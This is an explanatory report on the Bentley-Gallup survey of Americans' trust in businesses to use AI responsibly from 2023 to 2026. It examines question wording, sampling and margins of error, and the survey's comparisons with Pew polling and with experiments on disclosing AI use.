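# Americans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly: the Bentley-Gallup findings, 2023 to 2026

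## What the survey asks and how its percentages are produced

The Bentley-Gallup Business in Society Survey is an annual poll about the role of companies in American life. Bentley University, a business school in Massachusetts, and the polling company Gallup have run it since 2022, surveying several thousand US adults each year. Since 2023, Bentley and Gallup have asked respondents how much they trust businesses to use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly, and the share with at least some trust has never reached a third.

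| Edition | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least some trust | 21% | 23% | 31% | 27% |

Gallup (2025) published the figures for 2023 to 2025 in its report on the fourth edition, and Gallup (2026) added the 2026 figure. All four are estimates from samples, so a difference of two or four points between them may or may not reflect a real change in trust, depending on how Gallup produced them.

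AI is a side topic in the survey, which mostly covers pay, prices, the environment, workforce diversity and whether companies should take public positions on current events. The reports are intended for people who run companies. In the foreword to Gallup (2023), the report on the second edition, Bentley's president E. LaBrent Chrite wrote that the results should matter to business leaders who want to reach customers and keep good staff. Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) begins with the question of how executives can regain consumers' trust.

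In the press release for the first edition, Bentley University, the survey's sponsor, described its mission as creating leaders who make business a force for positive change. That mission gives it some interest in results that flatter business, but the AI figures are hardly flattering, and the wording of the question does not push respondents towards trust. Bentley's focus on business is more apparent in the follow-up questions. In 2024, for example, Gallup asked what businesses could do to reduce concern about AI, whereas a sponsor that advised legislators might have asked what Congress could do.

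### The question and its four answers

The trust question reads: "In general, how much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" Respondents choose between "a lot", "some", "not much" and "not at all". Gallup adds "a lot" and "some" to get the share with at least some trust, and adds "not much" and "not at all" to get the share with little or no trust. In 2024, as Gallup (2024) reported, 44% answered "not much" and 33% "not at all", which makes 77% with little or no trust and leaves 23% with at least some. (Bentley's 2026 web page prints the question without the words "in general". The page also shortens at least one other question, so this is probably editing and not a change in what respondents saw.)

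In each of the first three years the two shares add up to 100%, so Gallup either didn't offer a "no opinion" answer or left the people who chose it out of the calculation. The 2025 edition did report 9% as unsure on tariffs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), which reports results from another national poll about AI, includes people who answer "not sure" or refuse in the total. How a poll counts these people matters here because many people know little about AI. In 2024 only 64% of Bentley-Gallup respondents called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about it, so roughly a third of the sample rated companies' use of a technology they said they didn't know well. Some of those who answered "not much" may not have had a firm opinion.

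Headlines tend to omit the difference between "not much" and "not at all". In the foreword to the 2024 report, Chrite wrote that 77% "don't trust businesses" to use AI responsibly, although more than half of that group had chosen "not much", which literally means a little trust. On its 2026 page, Bentley similarly writes that 79% of adults aged 18 to 29 "don't trust businesses to use AI", leaving out the word "responsibly" as well. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 41% of that age group have no trust at all. The two headline shares are divided in the middle of the scale, between "some" and "not much", so a person who hesitates between those answers can move from one share to the other with only a small change of opinion.

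The word "businesses" is a larger problem because it covers both a corner shop that uses an AI program to answer email and the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Americans view small firms more favorably than large ones. In the 2023 edition, 85% said that small businesses have a positive effect on people's lives, and 42% said so of large ones. When Gallup mentioned no size, the figure was 63%, almost exactly midway, as one would expect if some respondents picture a local firm and others a corporation. The gap was even wider in Gallup's separate yearly poll on confidence in institutions, where 65% had confidence in small business and 14% in big business in 2023. Small business was still at 67% in June 2026, at the top of the list in Gallup's *Final Topline* (2026).

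The reports for 2023, 2024 and 2025 contain no such split for the trust question, so they don't show how much of the distrust concerns technology companies rather than employers, banks or shops. A narrower question from the Pew Research Center gives some idea. *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026) reported that 33% of US adults had confidence in tech leaders in Pew's November 2026 survey, a lower figure than for any other group in the survey. In May 2026, 41% of Bentley-Gallup respondents trusted businesses in general to act in society's best interest. The two polls used different questions, so the eight-point gap is only suggestive. But it fits the small-versus-large figures and makes it likely that answers to the trust question depend a good deal on which companies respondents think of.

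Gallup leaves "responsibly" undefined as well. Vint Cerf, a Google executive quoted in the 2023 report, tied responsible use to who experiences the risk. On the 2026 page, Bentley professor Marco Marabelli attributed young people's distrust to fears for their jobs and to the electricity and water that data centres need. A respondent could have any of these concerns in mind, or others such as privacy or fake pictures in advertisements. Two people who agree about what companies do with AI could therefore give opposite answers if only one of them considers replacing staff irresponsible.

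Vague wording distorts comparisons between years less than it does the percentage for any one year, as long as people interpret it the same way each time. Their interpretation may have changed, though. When Gallup first asked the question in May 2023, ChatGPT was less than six months old, and "using AI" probably brought different things to mind than it did three years later.

### The Gallup Panel

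The respondents belong to the Gallup Panel, a standing group of US adults who have agreed to take Gallup's surveys. Gallup began recruiting the panel in 2004, and it had about 110,000 active members in June 2022, according to a fact sheet by Gallup (2022). People can join only if Gallup invites them, and it finds people to invite by dialing random landline and mobile numbers or picking home addresses at random.

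Random recruitment gives each household a known chance of selection, which the theory behind a margin of error requires. Many online polls instead use opt-in panels, whose members may have answered an advertisement or come from a customer list. Gallup notes that the chance of selection into these panels is unknown.

Only the invitation to the panel is random. People then decide whether to join, and later whether to answer a particular survey. Gallup can reach about 80,000 panel members by email and writes to the others by post (Gallup, 2025). The Bentley-Gallup survey runs on the web, so it leaves those others out. People without email may trust companies' use of AI less than average, but the reports include no test of this.

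Gallup then weights the answers, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample resembles the population. If adults under 30 made up 10% of the respondents but 20% of the population, each would count double. Gallup corrects for unequal chances of selection and for nonresponse, and matches its samples to the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households, on gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region. This weighting cannot correct for differences in attitude between people who join survey panels and people of the same age and schooling who do not.

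### Margins of error and the design effect

The margin of error is the range around a percentage that allows for chance in the selection of respondents. Gallup states it at the 95% confidence level, which means that if Gallup repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true figure.

| Edition | Dates | Respondents | Margin of error (points) | Design effect | Effective sample size |
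|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | May 8-15 | 5,458 | ±1.8 | 1.8 | about 3,000 |
| 2024 | April 29-May 6 | 5,835 | ±2.1 | 2.7 | about 2,200 |
| 2025 | May 5-12 | 3,007 | ±2.8 | 2.5 | about 1,200 |
| 2026 | May 4-11 | 3,270 | about ±2.7 (estimate) | 2.5 (assumed) | about 1,300 |

Gallup published the dates, the numbers of respondents and the margins for 2023 to 2025. The last two columns follow from these by simple arithmetic. For a simple random sample of n people, the margin for a percentage near 50% is

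margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

With 5,458 people this comes to 1.33 points, but Gallup's margin for 2023 is 1.8. The difference is mostly the price of weighting. When some respondents count for several people each, the result depends heavily on which individuals happened to answer. The design effect expresses this loss as a ratio of variances, which equals the squared ratio of the margins:

design effect = (1.8 / 1.33)² ≈ 1.8

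The effective sample size is the number of respondents divided by the design effect. The 2023 edition was about as precise as a simple random sample of 3,000 people. The Annenberg Public Policy Center publishes its design effect, which allows a check on the method. For its 1,320 respondents and design effect of 1.67, the formula gives a margin of error of ±3.49 points, compared with the published ±3.48.

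The 2024 edition had 377 more respondents than the 2023 edition but was less precise, because the design effect rose from 1.8 to 2.7. Rounding in the published margins of error cannot account for a rise of that size, and the reports do not explain it. Some groups may have responded less that year, or Gallup may have deliberately sampled more people from small groups to report on them separately. Either would require heavier weights. In 2025 Gallup cut the number of respondents almost in half, and the effective sample fell to about two-fifths of its 2023 size.

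Gallup's summary page for 2026 gives the number of respondents but no margin of error. If the design effect was the same as in 2025, the margin is about ±2.7 points. The 2023 and 2024 design effects would give ±2.3 and ±2.8 points.

All of these are maximum margins, which apply to a share of 50%. The margin for a share p is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), so for the 23% in 2024 it is about ±1.8 points instead of ±2.1. Margins for subgroups are much wider. A group that makes up a fifth of the effective sample has a margin √5 times as large as the whole sample's, or about ±6 points in 2025 and 2026. Any figure about young adults has a margin of roughly this size.

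A change between two editions has a margin of its own. It is larger than either edition's margin, because both estimates contain error:

margin of the change = √(m₁² + m₂²)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the margins of the two editions. For 2024 and 2025 the result is √(2.1² + 2.8²) = 3.5 points, or about 3.1 after adjusting for shares of 23% and 31%. A smaller change could easily be due to chance alone.

The formula assumes that the two samples are independent, but all editions draw on one panel, so some people have probably answered in more than one year. Because a person's answers in two years tend to be similar, part of the sampling error cancels out of the difference, and the formula makes the margin somewhat too wide. If Gallup drew each sample independently from the 80,000 members with email, about 7% of the 2024 respondents would also have taken part in 2023. The reports do not state the real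 overlap, but it is likely to be higher, since people who answer one survey are more likely to answer the next. Even if 30% of the respondents were the same and their answers in the two years had a correlation of 0.6, the margin would shrink by only about a tenth.

Using the same panel each year also affects errors that the margin of error doesn't cover. If the panel overrepresents people who are comfortable with technology, it presumably does so every year, and most of the resulting bias cancels out when one edition is compared with another. The bias remains in each edition's percentages, so it would distort the 2026 figure of 27% more than the fall from 31%.

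## 2023: about eight in ten Americans have little or no trust

In May 2023, when Gallup first asked the trust question, 79% of US adults had little or no trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, with a margin of error of about ±1.5 points. That included 41% who answered "not much" and 38% who answered "not at all", a figure Gallup later confirmed. The other 21% answered "some" or "a lot". The chart in the 2023 report merges those two answers, so it doesn't show how many people trusted businesses a lot.

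A Pew Research Center survey conducted the same month got a similar result. *How Americans View Data Privacy* (2023), by McClain, Faverio and colleagues, found that 70% of people who had heard of AI had little or no trust in companies to use it responsibly. Another 24% had at least some, according to Science & Enterprise's *Little Trust in Companies' A.I. Use* (2023), and the rest were unsure or gave no answer. Excluding that last group raises the share with at least some trust to about 26%, four or five points above Gallup's. The wording may explain part of the gap, because Pew's milder negative answer was "very little" trust, and a lukewarm respondent might find Gallup's "not much" easier to choose.

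### How the finding reached the public

Stephanie Marken and Tara Nicola, who both work on education research at Gallup, first published the result on the company's website in *Three in Four Americans Believe AI Will Reduce Jobs*. The article probably came out on Wednesday, September 13, 2023, because Fox Business' *Study finds 75% of U.S. adults expect job pool to shrink* reported it as Wednesday's news. Bentley sent out nearly the same text through PR Newswire (2023) the next day.

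Marken and Nicola began with jobs, as their title suggests, and covered the tasks people thought AI did well or badly before turning to trust. News outlets picked whichever finding suited their readers. Fox Business led with jobs, and Tech Brew's *Americans side-eye AI in new Gallup poll* led with distrust. MediaPost's *Consumers See AI Helping With Online Content, Shopping Advice*, written for people in advertising, made the survey sound like good news.

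The full report followed that autumn and was out by October 17, when Rande Price of Digital Content Next, a trade body for online publishers, summarized it in *Americans are skeptical that AI will be used responsibly* (2023). Gallup opened the report's chapter on AI with trust, reversing the order of the article. Bentley put the result first in its list of highlights for the whole survey. On its web page *Business in Society Report 2023* (2023), Bentley University worded the result as "79% of Americans don't trust companies" to use AI responsibly. Like Bentley's later summaries, this wording treats "not much" trust as no trust, and it also replaces "businesses" with "companies".

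### Low trust in every group

Gallup described trust as "consistently low" among men and women and across races, ages, levels of education and political parties. Such agreement was unusual for this survey. Democrats were more than three times as likely as Republicans to want businesses to take public positions on current events, and 71% of adults aged 60 and older said businesses have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with 58% of those under 45. Gallup noted gaps like these throughout the report, including on other AI questions, but named no group as an exception on trust.

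Trust could be "consistently low" across groups even if some were several points above the national 21%. The share of adults under 30 with at least some trust was presumably below 30% in 2023, because Gallup reports that it was 30% in 2025, after trust had risen in every major group.

Like Gallup, Ipsos found that distrust was common in both parties. In its *Few Americans trust the companies developing AI systems to do so responsibly*, 83% did not trust AI developers to act responsibly, including 86% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. Ipsos asked only about the firms that build AI, so its percentages aren't comparable with Gallup's.

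### What else people said about AI

When asked whether AI does more harm or good, 40% of Americans said more harm, 10% said more good, and 50% said equal amounts. They were therefore much less negative about AI itself than about what businesses would do with it. Since 79% had little or no trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, at least 39% of adults lacked that trust but did not think AI does more harm than good.

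Views on whether AI does more harm than good varied more by age and race than Gallup's description of trust suggests. Gallup reported a year later that 30% of adults under 30 had thought AI did more harm than good, compared with 47% of those aged 45 to 59. About 70% of Asian adults and 67% of Black adults thought it did at least as much good as harm, compared with 60% of Hispanic adults and 59% of White adults.

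Opinion about jobs was more lopsided. Three-quarters of adults expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, 19% expected no effect and 6% expected more jobs. Marken and Nicola reported that 80% of people without a bachelor's degree expected fewer jobs, compared with 68% of people with one. The share also rose with age, from 66% of adults under 30 to 72% of those aged 30 to 44, 79% of those aged 45 to 59 and 80% of those 60 and older.

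Gallup also asked how well AI did each of nine tasks compared with a person. The table shows six of them. For most tasks, Gallup published a figure for only one of the two columns. The other figure is 100 minus the published one and may be off by a point because of rounding.

| Task | AI as good as a person or better | AI worse |
|---|---|---|
| Customizing online content | 68% | 32% |
| Recommending products or services | 65% | 35% |
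| Helping with homework or studying | 60% | 40% |
| Recommending medical advice | 38% | 62% |
| Driving a car | 32% | 68% |
| Recommending whom to hire | 31% | 69% |

Marken and Nicola reasonably took the top half of the table as a sign that consumers "see a place for AI", but many of the favorable answers were only ratings of "the same". According to Tech Brew, 38% thought AI was better than a person for online content, 27% for product recommendations and 26% for homework. The favorable majorities also concern tasks where a mistake does little harm, such as recommending products, whereas a bad hiring recommendation can lose someone a job. A respondent who thinks AI is worse than a person at choosing employees has a simple reason to call a company irresponsible for using it that way. Gallup did not report whether the people who rated AI poorly on these tasks also lacked trust.

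### Job losses as an explanation

Gallup didn't ask people why they lacked trust, so its staff's explanations in 2023 were conjectures. Gallup wrote in the full report that the distrust "may be partly due" to concern that AI would shrink the workforce. In their article, Marken and Nicola suggested that a lack of knowledge about AI "may explain" it. Price's summary dropped the hedge about jobs, calling their expected loss "one of the key concerns contributing to this skepticism".

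The shares of adults who expected fewer jobs (75%) and who had little or no trust (79%) were similar, but these figures don't show that one opinion explains the other. At least 54% of adults must have held both views, but opinions this common overlap heavily even when they are unrelated. In that case, about 59% of adults would hold both (75% of 79%).

Gallup did not publish a 2023 comparison of trust between people who expected job losses and people who did not, but age offers an indirect test. Adults under 30 were the least likely to expect fewer jobs, so if worry about jobs causes distrust, they should have trusted businesses more than older adults did. Gallup mentioned no such difference, which counts somewhat against the explanation.

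It does not count for much, because the difference to look for is small. Suppose that 85% of the people who expected job losses lacked trust, and 61% of everyone else. That would be a strong link, and it fits the overall figure of 79%. Between the oldest and youngest groups, the share expecting fewer jobs differed by 14 points, so the expected gap in trust is

0.14 × (85 − 61) ≈ 3 points

The margin of error for comparing the two age groups is roughly ±4 points, so the survey could easily have missed a gap of this size. The gap would be largest, at about 12 points, if everyone who expected job losses lacked trust, and even then Gallup could have described trust as low at every age.

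Young adults also had a lower opinion of business, especially large businesses, than older people did. That would tend to lower their trust, but they were also less worried about jobs, which would tend to raise it. Trust may have been similar at all ages because these two effects canceled out.

Another difficulty is that the jobs question measures what people expect, not how they feel about it. Many of the adults over 60 who expected fewer jobs had presumably retired and had no job to lose. A person can also expect AI to reduce employment without thinking that the businesses responsible are doing anything wrong.

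### Too little knowledge, or enough to be wary

Marken and Nicola wrote that many Americans still did not know what AI was or misunderstood it. They thought this might explain why people doubted AI's ability at certain tasks and distrusted businesses' use of it. Gallup published no measure of respondents' knowledge in 2023, so the survey is even less able to test this explanation than the one about jobs.

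The limited indirect evidence is mildly unfavorable. Pew asked its question only of people who had heard of AI, which is a low bar, and most of them still had little or no trust. In Gallup's survey, trust was also low among college graduates, who presumably knew more about AI on average. When Gallup did ask about knowledge of AI in 2024, nearly seven in ten of those who called themselves extremely knowledgeable had little or no trust.

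Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley, gave nearly the opposite explanation. He told Tech Brew he was surprised that distrust of how businesses would use AI had "permeated beyond the tech critics" into mainstream culture. He thought ordinary people could see the technology's faults for themselves, since anyone could try ChatGPT and find it brilliant much of the time and foolish now and then. He compared this to a doctor who usually gives very good advice but occasionally says something stupid, which would frighten most patients. In Bentley University's *Business in Society Report*, a web page on the trust result, he said he was "relieved" that the public had noticed how recklessly businesses were releasing AI products.

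So Bentley circulated two explanations within a short time. Its press release attributed people's distrust of businesses to knowing too little about AI, while its professor, Giansiracusa, thought people had learned enough to be wary. The first explanation implies that businesses should educate their customers. Giansiracusa thought that the technology itself had to become more reliable and easier to explain. Gallup moved some way towards his view in 2024, when *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* put openness about how businesses use AI ahead of education.

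Giansiracusa's surprise is understandable, but the 2023 survey could not show that distrust had spread, because it measured trust only once. Americans might have given much the same answer two years earlier, before most of them had used a chatbot.

The same survey also contains evidence about the reputation of business in general, which neither of Gallup's explanations involves. Most people thought well of businesses' effect on people's lives, but 68% said businesses did only a fair or poor job of making money ethically, and 70% said the same about paying fair wages. The 79% with little or no trust in businesses on AI is not far above those figures. Someone who already doubts that companies behave ethically could answer "not much" without fearing for jobs or knowing much about AI.

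## 2024 and 2025: trust rises, and transparency becomes the advice

When Gallup repeated the trust question in spring 2024, 77% of adults had little or no trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, and 23% had at least some, two points more than in 2023. The margin of error for a change like this is about ±2.3 points, so the rise could easily be due to chance. In 2025 the share with at least some trust rose another eight points, to 31%, which chance can't plausibly explain.

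| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change 2023-24 | Change 2024-25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least some trust | 21% | 23% | 31% | +2 (±2.3) | +8 (±3.1) |
| "Not much" | 41% | 44% | 41% | +3 (±2.7) | −3 (±3.5) |
| "Not at all" | 38% | 33% | 28% | −5 (±2.6) | −5 (±3.2) |
| AI does more harm than good | 40% | 31% | 31% | −9 (±2.6) | 0 (±3.2) |

In 2024, most of the change was among people who lacked trust. The share answering "not at all" fell five points, and the share answering "not much" rose three. The headline figure of 77% combines the two answers, so it doesn't show this shift.

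Opinions of AI itself improved much more. The share who thought AI does more harm than good fell from 40% to 31%, with a drop of at least seven points in every age group over 30. It fell from 47% to 34% among adults aged 45 to 59, but barely changed among those under 30, from 30% to 27%. Most of the shift was to the neutral answer, that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which rose from 50% to 56%.

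In a press release from Bentley University and Gallup (2024), Gallup's Stephanie Marken linked the improvement to Americans' growing familiarity with AI. Any such growth did little to raise trust in businesses.

### Knowledge of AI and trust

Marken and Nicola had suggested that people distrusted businesses' use of AI because they knew too little about it, and the 2024 edition made it possible to test this. Among the 9% of respondents who called themselves extremely knowledgeable about AI, nearly seven in ten had little or no trust, compared with 77% of all adults.

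This group has only about 525 people, an effective sample of roughly 195 after allowing for the design effect, so its margin of error is about ±6.5 points, only slightly less than the gap of about eight points. Even if the gap is real and knowledge causes it, lack of knowledge could explain only a small part of the distrust. If every adult became extremely knowledgeable and answered as this group did, just under 70% would still have little or no trust.

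Self-rated knowledge is a crude measure. In 2024, 72% of men and 57% of women called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable, but some of that difference may reflect confidence rather than knowledge. A person can also understand how a chatbot works without knowing how an insurer uses one.

Gallup wrote that people who know more about AI are generally less concerned about its effects. But 31% of people who were extremely knowledgeable about AI thought it does more harm than good, the same share as nationally. They were less likely to be neutral, because more of them thought AI does more good than harm (22%, compared with 13% nationally).

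### Opinion of AI and trust

Trust varied much more with whether people thought AI does more harm or more good. Of those who saw more harm, 55% had no trust at all in businesses to use it responsibly, compared with 16% of those who saw more good. The national figure was 33%, which implies that about 25% of people with a neutral view had no trust.

Fear of AI may make people distrust the companies that use it, or people who expect companies to cut corners may expect AI to do harm because companies are deploying it. A third factor, such as a recent layoff or a generally gloomy outlook, could also produce both answers. Gallup asked both questions in one survey, so the figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

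Comparing years helps a little. Suppose opinion of AI does drive trust, as strongly as the 2024 figures suggest. Between 2023 and 2024, nine points left the "more harm" group, six went to the neutral group and three to "more good". The share with no trust at all should then have fallen by about

(9 × 0.55) − (6 × 0.25) − (3 × 0.16) ≈ 3 points

It fell by five, which is within the margin of that prediction. In 2025 it fell by five more, but the "more harm" share stayed at 31%, so a change in people's overall opinion of AI can't explain the second fall.

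### The transparency question

In 2024 Gallup also asked what businesses could do to "most reduce Americans' concerns" about AI. Respondents could choose up to two actions from a list. *75% Of Workers Still Fearful Of AI Use In The Workplace* (Catacora, 2024) gave the results for six of the actions.

| Action | Chosen by |
|---|---|
| Be transparent about how AI is used in business practices | 57% |
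| Be clear about the sources of the data behind AI | 34% |
| Be clear about data privacy and security | 34% |
| Report the number of jobs lost or created | 26% |
| Communicate what they are doing to reduce risks | 25% |
| Educate the public about how to use AI | 13% |

Gallup concluded that transparency might help businesses more than education would. On Bentley University's web page *Americans don't trust the way businesses use AI*, two of the university's professors of computer information systems agreed that openness would help. Mareike Möhlmann called transparency critical for ethical reasons and said it could also relieve people's concerns. Marco Marabelli noted that algorithms can perpetuate discrimination, and predicted that businesses explaining their AI policies would seem more trustworthy and keep their customers' loyalty.

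The question supports this advice less than the 57% suggests. Five of the six actions involve sharing information about a company's AI, and none involves using AI less, keeping a person in charge of decisions or accepting outside inspection. With two choices each, the shares could total at most 200%. The six shares total 189%, which leaves only about 11% for any option missing from Catacora's list. The results therefore rank kinds of information, without showing that people would rather have information than restraint.

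The most popular action, being transparent about how a company uses AI, is also the broadest, since it includes explaining where its data comes from. The education option was to teach people to use AI, which would address only part of the lack of knowledge that Marken and Nicola described.

Bentley wrote in its headline that 57% "say they'd be less concerned" if businesses were transparent. But respondents were asked about Americans' concerns, not their own, and were guessing at the effect of openness they hadn't yet seen. People clearly want more transparency. In April 2025, the national Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found that 73% thought businesses were not transparent enough about their use of AI, and 13% disagreed. But people who want to know how a company uses AI may still think less of the company once they find out.

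### Experiments on disclosing AI use

*The transparency dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, reports 13 experiments comparing people or organizations that disclosed using AI with others that did not. Disclosure lowered trust in every experiment. More than 5,000 people took part, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI to help with grading. Trust fell by 18% for firms that disclosed AI use in their advertisements and by 20% for graphic designers who disclosed it.

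Disclosing AI use lowered trust even when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed the result. The drop was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it remained, which makes it less likely that education alone would solve the problem.

Schilke and Reimann think disclosure makes the work seem less legitimate, meaning less consistent with how people expect someone in that role to behave. They examined this in a smaller experiment, described in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026). Ninety-four participants imagined working at a warehouse company and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a coworker. Half learned that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT.

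Average trust in the director was 2.38 in that half, about 15% lower than the 2.81 in the other. With so few participants, the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.8. Participants who knew about ChatGPT found the director's methods less typical and judged him less committed to his job and less authentic. A dismissal letter is probably a harsh test, because people expect a manager to write one personally.

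Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues (2025), in *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency*, got a different result when real money was at stake. In two experiments with 1,637 people, one player decided how many points, worth ten cents each, to send to a partner. The points tripled, and the partner decided how many to return. Before the player decided, the partner wrote a message to win the player's trust, sometimes with AI suggesting text.

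AI help made little difference to how many points players sent, whether or not they knew about it. In the second experiment, messages written without AI earned slightly more points, but disclosure had no clear effect. The partners were strangers in a single transaction, and no one expected them to write like professionals, so they had less to lose by disclosing AI use than a professor or designer would.

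Results from journalism are also mixed. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, a systematic review, found no consistent penalty for AI involvement, although the few studies that measured trust rarely found an increase. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment with news readers, some disclosures lowered trust and others did not, and about two-thirds of participants preferred detailed disclosures. It concluded that readers' desire for transparency can conflict with their trust in the news. The same conflict could exist among the people who chose transparency in Gallup's survey.

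Even so, hiding AI use may be the worse choice for a business. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when someone else exposed it. For a company concerned only with trust, disclosure is better if

chance of exposure > loss from disclosure / loss from exposure

If exposure cost twice as much trust as disclosure, for example, openness would pay when the chance of exposure was above one half.

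Long (2025), in *The disclosure dilemma*, found a similar trade-off in an experiment with 1,500 people who read public health messages. Telling them at the start that AI had written a message made it less credible, and they retained 17% less of the information, but the institution kept its credibility. Telling them afterwards substantially damaged trust in the source. Because Gallup's question is about trust in institutions, this result gives some support to Gallup's advice. It suggests that openness can prevent a loss of trust, though not that it can win over people who already distrust businesses.

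These experiments mostly measured the reaction to one disclosure, whereas Gallup is advising businesses in general. Schilke and Reimann expect the penalty to shrink if AI use comes to seem routine. Widespread disclosure might speed that up, although the first companies to disclose would bear most of the penalty.

### The rise in 2025

The true rise in trust between the 2024 and 2025 editions was probably between five and eleven points. Gallup described trust as "slowly increasing", but four-fifths of the gain since 2023 came in that one year. The share of Americans who trusted businesses "not at all" fell to 28%, ten points lower than in 2023, while the share answering "not much" returned to its 2023 level. A majority, 69%, still had little or no trust.

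Gallup also reported that trust had risen significantly in every major demographic group. For a group that makes up a fifth of the sample, the margin of error for a change in trust is about seven points, so some of the increases may have been barely large enough to detect. But because trust rose in every group, it is unlikely that one unusual set of respondents produced the national result.

On Bentley University's web page *More Americans trust businesses to use AI*, Möhlmann said that as AI tools became part of daily life, "increased exposure and use seem to be fostering greater trust". Noah Giansiracusa also cited firsthand experience as a reason for the rise, along with better technology and more examples of useful AI. In 2023 he had thought that trying ChatGPT helped people see its faults. His two views are compatible if people noticed that the technology had improved.

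The 2025 report doesn't compare trust between people who use AI and people who don't, so it can't directly test whether familiarity was making people more comfortable. If it was, other opinions about AI should have improved too, but they hardly moved. The share who saw more good than harm in AI went from 13% in 2024 to 12% in 2025, concern about AI in hiring from 85% to 83%, and concern about AI driving vehicles from 83% to 81%. About three-quarters of adults still expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

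The exposure explanation fits young adults especially badly. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who thought AI does more harm than good rose from 27% to 36% in 2025, the same year their trust in businesses' use of it went up. People could grow used to companies using AI while still fearing its effects, but exposure would then have changed only one of several opinions it might be expected to change.

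Perceived openness is no better an explanation, given that nearly three-quarters of Americans told Quinnipiac that spring that businesses were not transparent enough.

Trust in businesses' use of AI may have risen partly because people came to view business more favorably in general. The share who wanted companies to take public positions on current events rose from 38% to 51%, and fewer people said that products had become less affordable (69%, down from 80%) or worse in quality (42%, down from 49%). But the evidence for this broader change is weak, because the share who said businesses have a positive effect on people's lives rose by only two points, to 65%.

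Later data further weaken the case for exposure as the main cause. Gallup reported that the share of adults who called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, yet trust fell in 2026. Laughlin (2026), in *AI Trust Report 2026*, found a similar pattern in surveys by the polling company Morning Consult. Trust in the AI industry peaked in October 2025 and then weakened, while people's reported use of AI kept rising. If exposure did raise trust in 2025, something else outweighed its effect in 2026.

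## 2026: trust falls, most of all among young adults

In May 2026, 27% of US adults had at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, down four points from the year before. Gallup published the result in July and wrote that trust had "edged downward". Opinions of AI itself changed more. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose eight points to 39%, close to the 40% recorded in 2023.

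| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least some trust | 31% | 27% | −4 (±3.5) |
| "Not much" | 41% | 42% | +1 (±3.8) |
| "Not at all" | 28% | 31% | +3 (±3.6) |
| AI does more harm than good | 31% | 39% | +8 (±3.7) |
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs | 73% | 79% | +6 (±3.3) |

The margins assume a design effect of 2.5, as in 2025, which puts the fall in trust just outside its margin. But the published percentages are whole numbers, so the unrounded fall could be from three to five points. If all rounding errors are equally likely, there is about one chance in seven that it was smaller than the margin. Trust probably fell, but the change could still be due to chance. The six-point rise since 2023 is much more certain, with a margin of ±2.8 points.

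Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops* (2026), an article on a Turkish news site, gives the 31% figure for "not at all", and the 42% for "not much" is the remainder. The article gives the wrong year for another of the survey's results, so the 31% needs some caution, but it fits Gallup's results for young adults, among whom the share with no trust at all rose steeply.

### Young adults and Republicans

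Gallup reported that trust fell most among adults under 30 and, among the political groups, most among Republicans.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18-29: at least some trust | 30% | 20% | −10 (±7.5) |
| Ages 18-29: no trust at all | 29% | 41% | +12 (±8.2) |
| Ages 18-29: AI does more harm than good | 36% | 47% | +11 (±8.5) |
| Ages 18-29: AI will reduce US jobs | 62% | 75% | +13 (±8.0) |
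| Republicans: at least some trust | 41% | 35% | −6 (±6.9) |

These margins assume that young adults made up 20% of the effective sample and Republicans 30%, roughly their shares of the adult population. The fall in young adults' trust exceeds its margin, and would even if they made up only 12% of the effective sample. The true fall may be smaller than ten points, because the most extreme of several group results is usually partly due to chance.

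Young adults account for about half of the national decline. They make up a fifth of the population, so a ten-point drop among them lowers the national figure by two points. This implies that trust fell by only about 2.5 points among adults aged 30 and older, which is well within a margin of error of ±4 points.

The gap between those two falls is 7.5 points, slightly less than its margin of error of ±8.5 points, so the headline figures alone don't prove that young adults lost more trust than older adults. The "not at all" answers are better evidence. If Harici's national figure is right, the share giving that answer rose by 12 points among young adults but only about one point among adults aged 30 and older, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

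Pew Research Center also found young adults turning against AI. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reported on Pew's survey of 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28. Of those under 30, 55% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up 24 points since 2021, and 73% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 61% in 2024. The increase in the share expecting job losses is almost the same size as Gallup's, though Pew surveyed different people and asked somewhat different questions.

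Young adults' trust rose in 2025 even as their opinion of AI worsened, but both declined in 2026. Gallup described the 2025 rise as significant in every major group, so young adults' trust is now probably no higher than in 2024, and possibly lower.

The six-point fall among Republicans may be due to chance, since they would have to make up about 40% of the effective sample for it to reach the margin of error. They remain the most trusting political group, with 35% having at least some trust, compared with roughly 24% of everyone else.

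### Fear for jobs and the environment

In 2023, Gallup suggested that people distrust businesses partly because they expect AI to cost jobs. The 2026 results fit that explanation better than those of any earlier edition. More Americans expected AI to cost jobs as trust fell, and both changes were largest or nearly largest among young adults. The share of young adults who expect AI to increase the number of jobs fell from 14% in 2025 to 5% in 2026.

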